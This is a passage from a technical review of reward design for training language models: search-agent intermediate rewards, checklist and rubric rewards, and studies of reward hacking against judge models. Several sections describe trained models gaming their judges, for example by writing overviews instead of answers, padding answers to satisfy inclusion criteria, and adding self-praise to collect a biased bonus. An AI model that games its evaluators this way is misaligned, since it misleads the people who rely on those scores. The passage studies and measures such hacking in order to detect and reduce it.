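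The usual reward for such agents is exact match, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds New York City but names the wrong mayor gets the same 0 as one that answers wrongly without searching, while an agent that already remembers Dinkins gets 1 without searching.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, examined a model with 3 billion parameters after training it with exact match as the reward. In 23% of its attempts, the model skipped searching, repeated a query or sent an invalid one. It answered correctly in 20% of these attempts and in 52% of the others. Hard questions may cause both repeated queries and wrong answers, so poor searching may not explain the whole gap. Luo, Cheng and colleagues found that for about 71% of 1,072 wrong answers from Search-R1, none of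 the documents the agent retrieved contained the right answer.

### Reference answers from a stronger model: GlobalRAG

GlobalRAG gets its reference answers from GPT-4o, which breaks each training question into sub-questions, answers them using a search engine, and combines the results. Luo, Cheng and colleagues keep only the 8,394 questions whose final answer is exactly right.

During training, a program matches the agent's sub-questions to those in the reference plan. The reward for sub-answers is

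R_step = (1/n) Σ F1(agent's answer, reference answer),

where n is the number of sub-questions in the reference plan, and unmatched ones count as zero. F1 measures the overlap in words. If the agent answers "New York" where the reference is "New York City", all of its words are right but it has only two of the three, so F1 is 0.8. If it then names the wrong mayor, R_step is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

Two more rewards concern the plan itself. R_str compares its structure with that of the reference plan, and R_sem compares the wording of the matched sub-questions. With R_form for correct formatting and R_answ for exact match, the total is

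R = w_t (0.1 R_form + 0.5 R_str + 0.5 R_sem + 0.5 R_step) + R_answ,

w_t = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 45)/10)).

The weight w_t is 0.99 at the start of training, 0.5 at step 45 and 0.004 at step 100, halfway through. Until about step 35, a wrong answer can therefore outscore a right one. In the mayor example, a perfect plan with a correct city and a wrong mayor earns up to 1.34, while a correct answer without a usable plan earns about 1.

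The table shows exact match for a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over five sets of questions that mostly need several steps.

| Training reward | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| GlobalRAG | 27.3% |
| without R_str | 26.0% |
| with w_t fixed | 25.3% |
| without R_sem | 25.2% |
| without R_step | 23.2% |
| Search-R1, trained on the same questions | 23.5% |

Without the reward for sub-answers, GlobalRAG did no better than Search-R1, so the rewards for a good plan seem to have helped only when combined with it. With the same training questions, GlobalRAG led Search-R1 by 3.8 points here, 5.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.7 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper's headline gain of 14.2% is relative to StepSearch, an earlier system that rewards individual searches, and corresponds to 3.4 points.

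R_step checks the sub-answer but not the evidence for it. In one published example, the agent had to name the wife of the producer of the film *Dolores Claiborne*. It read that Taylor Hackford had directed the film, entered him as the producer, and reached the expected answer, Helen Mirren. If Hackford's name is also in the reference, the agent earns full credit for a step that its evidence did not support.

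### Answers known before the question: InfoFlow

*InfoFlow* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses 18,000 questions whose intermediate answers come from how the questions were made. A program starts with the final answer and builds a tree of related people, places and things around it. A language model then writes a question that requires working through the tree. Another model picks the most important entries as sub-goals and gives them weights s_i that add up to 1.

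One question asks for a literary genre defined by a novelist whom Charles Dickens mentored and who used the legend of the Hope Diamond in a novel. The answer is the sensation novel. The sub-goals are Wilkie Collins (weight 0.6), Charles Dickens (0.2) and *The Moonstone* (0.2). The reward is

R = R_final + 0.3 × Σ s_i,

where R_final is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the sub-goals the agent has solved. A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.3, so a correct answer always outscores a wrong one.

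Luo, Qian and colleagues do not specify how they detect a solved sub-goal. If the detector only checks for the name, the agent gets credit for finding Dickens without searching, because his name is already in the question.

### What group normalisation does to the factor of 0.3

InfoFlow trains with GRPO, the algorithm that BEACON also builds on, which scores each attempt at a question as

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

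where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

The four attempts below are invented because the paper does not work through an example. InfoFlow uses eight attempts per question. In the first case, attempt 1 gives the right answer. In the second, attempt 1 solves the same sub-goals but gives a wrong answer, so all four attempts fail.

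| Attempt | Sub-goals solved | Reward, one success | Score | Reward, all fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three | 1.30 | 1.69 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 2 | all three | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Dickens, *The Moonstone* | 0.12 | −0.60 | 0.12 | −0.47 |
| 4 | none | 0 | −0.84 | 0 | −1.41 |

When all four fail, each reward is 0.3 × S_i, where S_i is the weighted share of sub-goals solved. The mean and the standard deviation also contain the factor 0.3, so it cancels:

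A_i = (0.3 S_i − 0.3 mean(S)) / (0.3 std(S)) = (S_i − mean(S)) / std(S).

A factor of 0.03 or 3 would give the same scores. Sub-goal rewards let the agent learn from these four attempts, which would otherwise all earn 0. Training encourages the failed attempts that solved the most sub-goals, as strongly as it would if sub-goals were the whole task.

Attempt 2 is the same in both cases, but its score is −0.25 when another attempt succeeds and 0.94 when none does. The factor of 0.3 limits the influence of sub-goals only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it also cancels when every attempt succeeds. If three correct attempts solve all the sub-goals and a fourth misses only Dickens, the fourth scores −1.73, although its answer is right and its reward is 1.24, compared with 1.30 for the others.

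Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard questions. After supervised fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter version of InfoFlow failed all four of its attempts on 46% of test questions. The share would be lower with eight attempts.

GlobalRAG uses the same normalisation, so w_t also cancels when every attempt in a group gives a wrong answer. By step 100, the plan and sub-answer rewards are tiny compared with the answer reward, but they still determine the scores in these groups. When Luo, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weights on the two plan rewards, performance dropped abruptly late in training. This effect may help explain the drop, though they did not test this. Many programs add a small constant to the standard deviation, which would weaken the effect as w_t approaches zero.

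### How much the sub-goals added to InfoFlow

With a 7-billion-parameter model, InfoFlow averaged 46.2% on seven standard question sets, while the best earlier system in the comparison averaged 42.5% and Search-R1 averaged 37.0%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 much harder questions, InfoFlow scored 23.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro (19.0%) but below GPT-5 (55.9%).

InfoFlow also has a second model that summarises search results, a round of supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts, and suggested queries for agents that are stuck. The ablation separates these from the sub-goal reward:

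| Version | Seven standard sets | BrowseComp-Plus | 300 InfoSeek questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoFlow | 46.2% | 23.2% | 47.8% |
| without sub-goal reward | 44.9% | 21.4% | 44.5% |
| without suggested queries | 45.8% | 20.1% | 42.1% |
| without fine-tuning | 38.4% | 10.2% | 32.5% |

The training questions came from InfoSeek. The sub-goal reward accounts for about 15 more correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus and 10 more on InfoSeek, a much smaller gain than fine-tuning contributed. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but results were better with the sub-goal reward in all three columns.

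### Rewarding the evidence instead of the steps

DeSA, a system by Wang, Wei and colleagues, needs no intermediate answers. It first trains the agent on a recall reward, which is 1 if the correct final answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and 0 otherwise, and then on exact match alone. In the mayor example, the agent gets the recall reward for retrieving a page that contains Dinkins's name, but no reward for finding out that the city is New York.

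The figures below are for the 3-billion-parameter model over seven question sets. A flawed search is one with any of the faults described earlier, such as a repeated query.

| Training | Attempts with flawed searches | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA after recall training | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA after both stages | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

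Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried more complicated rewards for the first stage and concluded that simple recall generally works better. The final average, with each question set weighted equally, was 36.3% with simple recall, 35.4% when the reward was the share of retrieved documents containing the answer, and 34.7% when they added a penalty for flawed searches.

The evidence that simple recall works better than the share of documents is weak. Almost two-thirds of the gap comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and the difference there is about five answers. The researchers also did not test rewards for sub-answers, so their result does not contradict GlobalRAG's.

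Recall is also a proxy that an agent can exploit. When Wang, Wei and colleagues continued the first stage beyond about 50 steps, recall kept rising while exact match fell abruptly. They switch to exact match just before the fall, because an agent that switched later needed much more training to recover. An agent trained on an equal mixture of the two rewards from the start averaged 35.0%, better than Search-R1's 33.6% but below the two-stage result.

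False positives are easy to construct too. For the question "Which bank has more branches, China CITIC Bank or UniCredit?", almost any page about UniCredit contains the correct answer, even if it doesn't give the number of branches. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists two stricter rewards. AutoRefine requires the answer to appear in the agent's notes on what it has read. R-Search has another model answer the question from the evidence and scores that answer against the reference.

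*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found no significant benefit from a retrieval reward given only when the final answer was wrong and the format correct. Increasing the reward's weight consistently lowered performance. This is roughly what one would expect from GRPO's normalisation, because a larger weight changes nothing in groups where every attempt fails but narrows the gap between right and wrong answers in groups where some succeed. The study also found no benefit under PPO, which does not normalise rewards in this way.

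Some of the disagreement may come from how systems distribute the reward over the agent's steps. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Pan (2026) compared several retrieval rewards under matched training conditions and found that both the choice of reward and which steps received credit for it affected training.

### Rewards without reference sub-answers: SubSearch

In *SubSearch*, Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026) compute intermediate rewards from the agent's queries and the documents it retrieves. They call these rewards intrinsic because no person or judge model scores the steps, although the final answer is still scored against a reference answer.

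The answerability of a query is the average cosine similarity between its vector and those of the top three documents. When the agent splits a question into n sub-questions, it also receives a decomposition reward,

D = 0.5 × coverage + 0.5 × split.

Coverage is the similarity between the original question and the average of the sub-questions' vectors. The split term is

(1/n) Σ [similarity to the original × (1 − average similarity to the other sub-questions)].

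Suppose the agent splits the question about the banks into one sub-question for each bank. Each sub-question has a similarity of 0.8 to the original question and 0.6 to the other sub-question (made-up numbers). Coverage is then 0.89, split is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and D is about 0.61. If the agent instead asks about UniCredit twice, split falls to 0 and D falls to 0.40.

The total reward is

r = R_answer + β (1 − R_answer) × ½ (average answerability + average D) + r_form,

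where R_answer is exact match and r_form rewards correct formatting. The weight β increases when the agent has recently been getting few answers right. The middle term is zero for a correct answer, so the agent earns intermediate rewards only when it fails. Petcu and colleagues chose this because a plain weighted sum penalised correct answers with poorly worded sub-questions.

The table shows exact-match scores averaged over seven question sets, for models with 3 billion parameters. Unlike the base model, the instruct model has been trained to follow instructions.

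| Method | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 31.2% | 33.6% |
| Prompt to split questions, exact match only | 32.2% | not reported |
| SubSearch | 36.7% | 30.3% |

On the base model, the intermediate rewards added about 4.5 points over the prompt alone. On the instruct model, SubSearch scored below Search-R1 on all seven sets. Petcu and colleagues trained that version for 200 steps instead of 600 because it tended to collapse earlier.

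In a separate comparison of training curves, the intermediate rewards improved performance on HotpotQA, whose questions often need several facts, but hurt performance on Natural Questions, where most questions don't need to be split. Yet the final base model scored 46.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 40.1% for the version with the prompt alone.

### Correct steps or tidy ones

SubSearch's intermediate rewards measure whether a query resembles the documents it retrieves, and whether the sub-questions cover the original question without repeating each other. They do not depend on whether the agent answers a sub-question correctly, or on its confidence, since the formula does not include the probability that the model assigns to an answer.

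One of the paper's failed examples shows the difference. The agent had to find the theatre where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist. It correctly identified the composer as Andrew Lippa, but its next query asked again about the composer of *Big Fish* instead of naming him. The results were mostly about the musical, and the agent answered with the Broadway theatre where the show had opened. Answerability was probably high because the query and the documents shared a subject, even though the search could not help.

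Petcu and colleagues do not report how the accuracy of sub-answers changed as the intermediate rewards rose, so there is no direct evidence that the two rise together. The gain on the base model shows that rewards of this kind can improve final answers, perhaps because better queries retrieve more useful documents. But the other systems' ablations suggest that well-formed intermediate steps alone are a poor guide to accuracy. GlobalRAG's plan rewards brought no gain without the check on sub-answers. DeSA's penalty for flawed searches reduced them from 14.6% to 5.1% of attempts after the first stage, but the agent retrieved the right answer less often during training and ended up less accurate.

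## Checklists made from an instruction, and what happens when models are trained on them

Reinforcement learning can also train a language model to write better answers. The language goal is then the user's request, and the whole answer counts as a single action. For many requests, no program or reference answer can determine whether the answer is good, so there is no task reward to add a bonus to. Checklist methods turn the request into a list of questions about the answer and use the score on that list as the entire reward. Policy invariance offers no protection here because it depends on having a task reward.

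Most of this work trains models on single responses. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists 19 methods, of which 11 deal with text, mathematics or code, four with images or audio, and only four with agents that act over many steps. Web-Shepherd's checklists guided a web agent's choice of actions but did not train the agent.

### From a request to a weighted checklist

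Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). For the request to make a sentence with "dense", the checklist has two questions:

1. Does the text contain the word "dense"? (weight 100)
2. Is it a coherent and grammatical sentence? (weight 75)

RLCF then goes through these steps:

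1. The model in training writes two responses to the request.
2. A judge model with 72 billion parameters scores each response on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and RLCF takes the average.
3. If a program can check the question exactly, as it can for the first one here, RLCF averages the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's score.
4. The weighted average over all the questions is the response's score.
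5. The response with the higher score becomes the preferred one of the pair.

Suppose one response is "Dense the forest was of trees." On the first question, the judge gives it 90 and the program gives it 100, for an average of 95. On the second, the judge gives it 10. The questions have weights of 100 and 75, so its total is (100 × 95 + 75 × 10)/175 ≈ 59. Suppose the other response, "The fog was dense.", scores 99 and 96 on the two questions. Its total is about 98, so it becomes the preferred response.

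Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of response pairs whose scores differ most on at least one question, and train on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so 98 against 59 has the same effect as 60 against 59. The pairs come from the model as it was before training, so it has less opportunity to exploit the judge than under a method that keeps scoring new responses as the model changes.

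### Questions taken from flawed responses

The simplest way to make a checklist is to ask a language model to extract one from the request. Viswanathan and colleagues found that such a checklist can merely restate the request, so they also tried deriving the questions from flawed responses. Four smaller models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, write responses of varying quality. A larger model then lists the ways such responses can fail and turns each into a weighted question.

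The researchers compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 requests and preferred the one based on flawed responses 56% of the time, against 38% for the direct one. The clearest difference was in how many questions covered a single aspect of the response (90% against 68%). On 500 requests, GPT-4o also preferred the checklists based on flawed responses overall, but it rated them less comprehensive than the direct ones, while the researchers had rated them more comprehensive. So it is unclear whether flawed responses help find requirements that a direct checklist would omit.

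The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 130,000 requests from real users. The first three tests measure whether responses obey explicit constraints. The last two measure win rates against versions of GPT-4, as scored by a judge model. All figures are percentages.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
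|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| the same judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| direct checklist | 76.9 | 84.3 | 72.8 | not reported | not reported |
| checklist from flawed responses | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The most informative comparison is between training on the checklist and training on a single overall score from the same judge. Training on the checklist made from flawed responses raised all five results, while training on the overall score lowered all five. One published example suggests why. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

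RLCF's gains were smaller than Skywork's on the two tests of general quality, and they did not carry over fully to a version of the model without instruction training. On FollowBench, that version did better after imitating ordinary conversations (55.8%) than after RLCF (51.7%).

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested how often checklist scores pick the better of two fixed responses. ArmoRM, another trained reward model, was more accurate than the checklist scores in three of four categories, but training on it gave worse results on all the constraint tests. As with Huang and colleagues' reward models in Crafter, accuracy on fixed examples did not predict training results.

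### Overviews instead of answers

In early experiments, models trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. Suppose a user requests a story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter, and the checklist covers whether the text includes the keeper, the letter and an ending. A paragraph describing such a story could meet all three criteria, and a judge who passed it would not clearly be wrong, because none of them requires the text to be a story.

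Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The requirement is that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. They do not report how often models wrote overviews before or after this change.

The requirement cannot outweigh a long checklist. One published list has five questions with a total weight of 420, so the requirement, added as a sixth question, would make up about 19% of the score. That may still be enough to rank a real answer above an overview that does equally well on the other questions. The requirement also combines several demands in one question, although Viswanathan and colleagues recommend a single aspect per question because it is easier to check.

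### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging the answer to a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the rubric score directly as the reward while the model trains. With weight w_j for criterion j, and c_j equal to 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A fourth type, called a pitfall, has a weight of 0.9 and counts as met if the answer avoids a certain mistake. Here is a made-up rubric for the question "Why does ice float on water?", with two answers:

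| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| says that ice is less dense than liquid water | 1.0 | met | met |
| explains that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules further apart | 0.7 | not met | not met |
| says that the difference is about 9% | 0.3 | met | met |
| avoids claiming that trapped air makes ice float | 0.9 | met | not met |
| **Reward** | | **2.2/2.9 ≈ 0.76** | **1.3/2.9 ≈ 0.45** |

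An answer of just "I don't know" would earn 0.9/2.9 ≈ 0.31 for avoiding the mistake. If the rubric's only criterion is that the answer matches a reference, the formula becomes the exact-match reward used for search agents. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but it is harder to see how the judge arrived at the rating.

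A stronger language model, given a reference answer, writes rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 3,500 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The score was 23.9% when the judge had only the prompt and the answer, 32.0% with rubrics written without a reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics based on one. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%.

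In the main experiments, the best version improved on a judge without rubrics by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and that test, so some of the improvement could come from answers that suit this judge. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that does not depend on the judge's opinion, the relative gain was at most 7%.

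### A training judge compared with three stronger ones

The most direct measurement of reward hacking with rubrics also used GPT-4o-mini as a training judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once in each domain with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in training.

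With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both domains, but the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured what they call the exploitation rate. They took the criteria the model had just learned to satisfy, meaning those that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but had rejected at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

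| Training judge | Domain | Criteria wrongly accepted before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The third column gives the share of all criteria that are false positives, using the panel's majority verdict as the reference. The exploitation rate is much higher partly because it covers only criteria whose verdict has just changed to "met", and an inconsistent judge will change some verdicts by mistake even if the model learns nothing.

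The exploitation rate can also rise because genuine progress slows. If the model gains 61 true and 39 false credits in one period, then 21 true and 39 false credits in a later one, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even though the number of false credits is unchanged. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of false credits grew too, but the exploitation rate alone does not separate the two causes.

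HealthBench scores are better evidence that the answers became worse. With the weak judge, the medical model's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain but remaining above the original model's score. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and then held almost steady. The weak judge's reward did not reflect the decline, since it was at or near its highest at the end of every run.

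Training larger models did not reduce exploitation. The medical models with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 false credits into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, an answer might give a dose but omit a required warning about alcohol.
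- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it, or left out a required reason or qualification.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a passage on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training.

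Because a panel of large models is expensive, the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled ten answers, and calculated how probable each answer was with the rubric and without it. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference per token,

Δ = average[log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)].

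This measure is usually negative and moves towards zero as the model becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if it saw the rubric. Within each of the four runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training without consulting a stronger judge.

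In the same test, the original model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions and 0.65 on science questions when the rubric was in its prompt. No model trained on the weak judge's reward came close to these scores when it answered without the rubric. The original model could already meet many of the criteria if it knew what they were.

### When the criteria leave something out

The panel in these comparisons used the same rubrics as the training judge, so it could not detect problems that the rubrics did not cover. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the same three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's answers, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

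The ratings made without the rubric help explain the reversal. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or check that something is absent made up 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of verification and absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The medical answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

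A person can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a model might add. The rubric on ice penalises the claim about trapped air, but an answer that said ice floats because it is colder would lose no points. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with changed weights.

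A stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one (1.02 in a separate evaluation). In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best case, the strong judge in science, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on only 37.6% of prompts when it did not see the rubric.

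The comparison without a rubric has its own bias. Its prompt makes conciseness one of five qualities to rate and tells the judges to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it is the opposite of what the rubrics rewarded. No physicians compared the two sets of answers, and each setting had only one training run.

### Judges with a known bias

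Real judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to say which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a single bias on purpose. Their training reward is

J_biased = J_clean + 0.5 × b,

where J_clean is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and b is 1 if a second judge detects a certain feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features are particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. None of them makes the answer better, so if the biased score rises while the clean one stalls or falls, the researchers know the cause.

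Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on each of two prompt sets, one for instruction following and one from HealthBench. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did not appear with the blessings bias on the instruction-following prompts or with the layout bias on HealthBench. They suspect that the model rarely produced those features by chance and would have needed longer to discover the bonus.

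Hacking began sooner when the feature was more strongly associated with successful answers early in training. The researchers measured this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. For example, if 20% of successful answers and 32% of the others contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.20/0.80)/(0.32/0.68) ≈ 0.53. In the three instruction runs, hacking began at step 478 with a ratio of 0.53, at step 301 with 0.86, and at step 116 with 1.09. A feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as the model improves, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus.

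Training without an added bias raised the score on a test of instruction following from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus and fell to 36.1 with it. But on Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model, the instruction model trained with the bonus scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without it.

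If clean scores run from 0 to 1, the added bonus is worth as much as half of a perfect score. Because the bonus is so large, the experiments are better evidence of how models discover a bias than of how much harm a typical judge's biases do.

### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) change which criteria count at each training step. Their training judge, or proxy judge, is again GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps they also use a "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Both judges grade answers to prompts outside the training set.

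They track two measures of hacking. The proxy-gold gap is the proxy judge's score minus the gold judge's. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted criteria. The proxy judge accepts 70 and the gold judge accepts 30, including one that the proxy judge rejected. The gap is 40 points and the overclaim fraction is 41%. In the runs, the two figures were usually close because the proxy judge seldom rejected a criterion that the gold judge accepted.

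When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics without dropout, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2% while the proxy score climbed to 72%, widening the gap between them from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. Answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. In the example about ice, dropout could remove only one of the four criteria. If it removed the one about trapped air, both answers would score 1.3/2.0 = 0.65 on that step, and the model would learn nothing from the difference between them.

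On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over the others by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor. Dropout also adds noise, and it adds more when a lead comes from one criterion than when it comes from many. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 points because of ten criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first lead becomes either 10 or 0, while the second is between 3 and 7 about 89% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of tricks aimed at one criterion, but they call it an intuition, not an established mechanism.

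By the same reasoning, dropout should do little to discourage a template of headings and lists that satisfies ten style criteria at once. Yang, Guo and colleagues address part of this problem with Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. If three criteria express the same requirement, separate dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while Block Dropout removes them half the time. Block Dropout gave better gold scores than separate dropout in both domains and at all three model sizes.

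The table shows the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine: best | Medicine: late | Medicine: overclaim | Science: best | Science: late | Science: overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
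| about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. A developer who stopped the ordinary science run at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. But stopping at the right time requires a gold judge or some other warning sign. The training reward was no use for this because it was between 94.8% and 98.0% late in training in all six runs.

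The gains in medicine are small, and each setting had one run. Dropping half of the medical criteria did not improve the late gold score of the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Its late gold score in medicine was 27.0%, and its overclaim fraction was 42.2%.

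### How far a stronger judge can stand in for the truth

Yang, Guo and colleagues allow that their gold judge may be biased, so they rely on the change in the gap between the proxy and gold scores, not its size. They argue that a fixed bias would shift every gold score by the same amount, so it could not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. This argument fails if the gold judge's errors depend on the kind of answer. By the end of the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, and a judge might be stricter with long answers for reasons unrelated to their content. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and point to the repeated headings and placeholder lists in those answers as separate evidence of hacking.

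Comparing judges with human experts shows how much a stronger judge adds. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their judges against about 3,200 decisions by medical experts and a similar number by science experts. They scored the judges using macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to criteria the experts marked as met and criteria they marked as not met.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
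| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| the three panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

By this measure, the strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. The weak judge was only about four to six points behind, but training with it gave much worse results. One likely reason is that the test used ordinary answers from older models, while a model in training produces more and more of the answers its judge overrates.

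The panel members agree with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria. Although this is a different measure on different answers, it suggests that they agree partly because they share habits. If they also share errors, the panel would miss any hacking that exploits those errors. Experts also disagree among themselves, and according to Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's agreement with the experts is within the range that other studies report between human graders.

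In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found similar limits with other judges. On 819 decisions about students' chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. A much smaller model trained on this task had reached 86.8%. When Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the same research reports from three systems, they agreed on 78.5% of criteria. Claude gave one system's reports 0.62 and Gemini gave them 0.77, but both ranked the systems in the same order.

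A stronger judge is useful for detecting when a model has begun to exploit a weaker judge, and for comparing models whose scores differ widely. Its scores cannot guarantee that an answer is good, because it may share the weaker judge's errors and, if it uses the same rubric, will miss whatever the rubric omits.

### Repairing the criteria before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find such omissions before a model can exploit them. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats two steps, for at most seven rounds:

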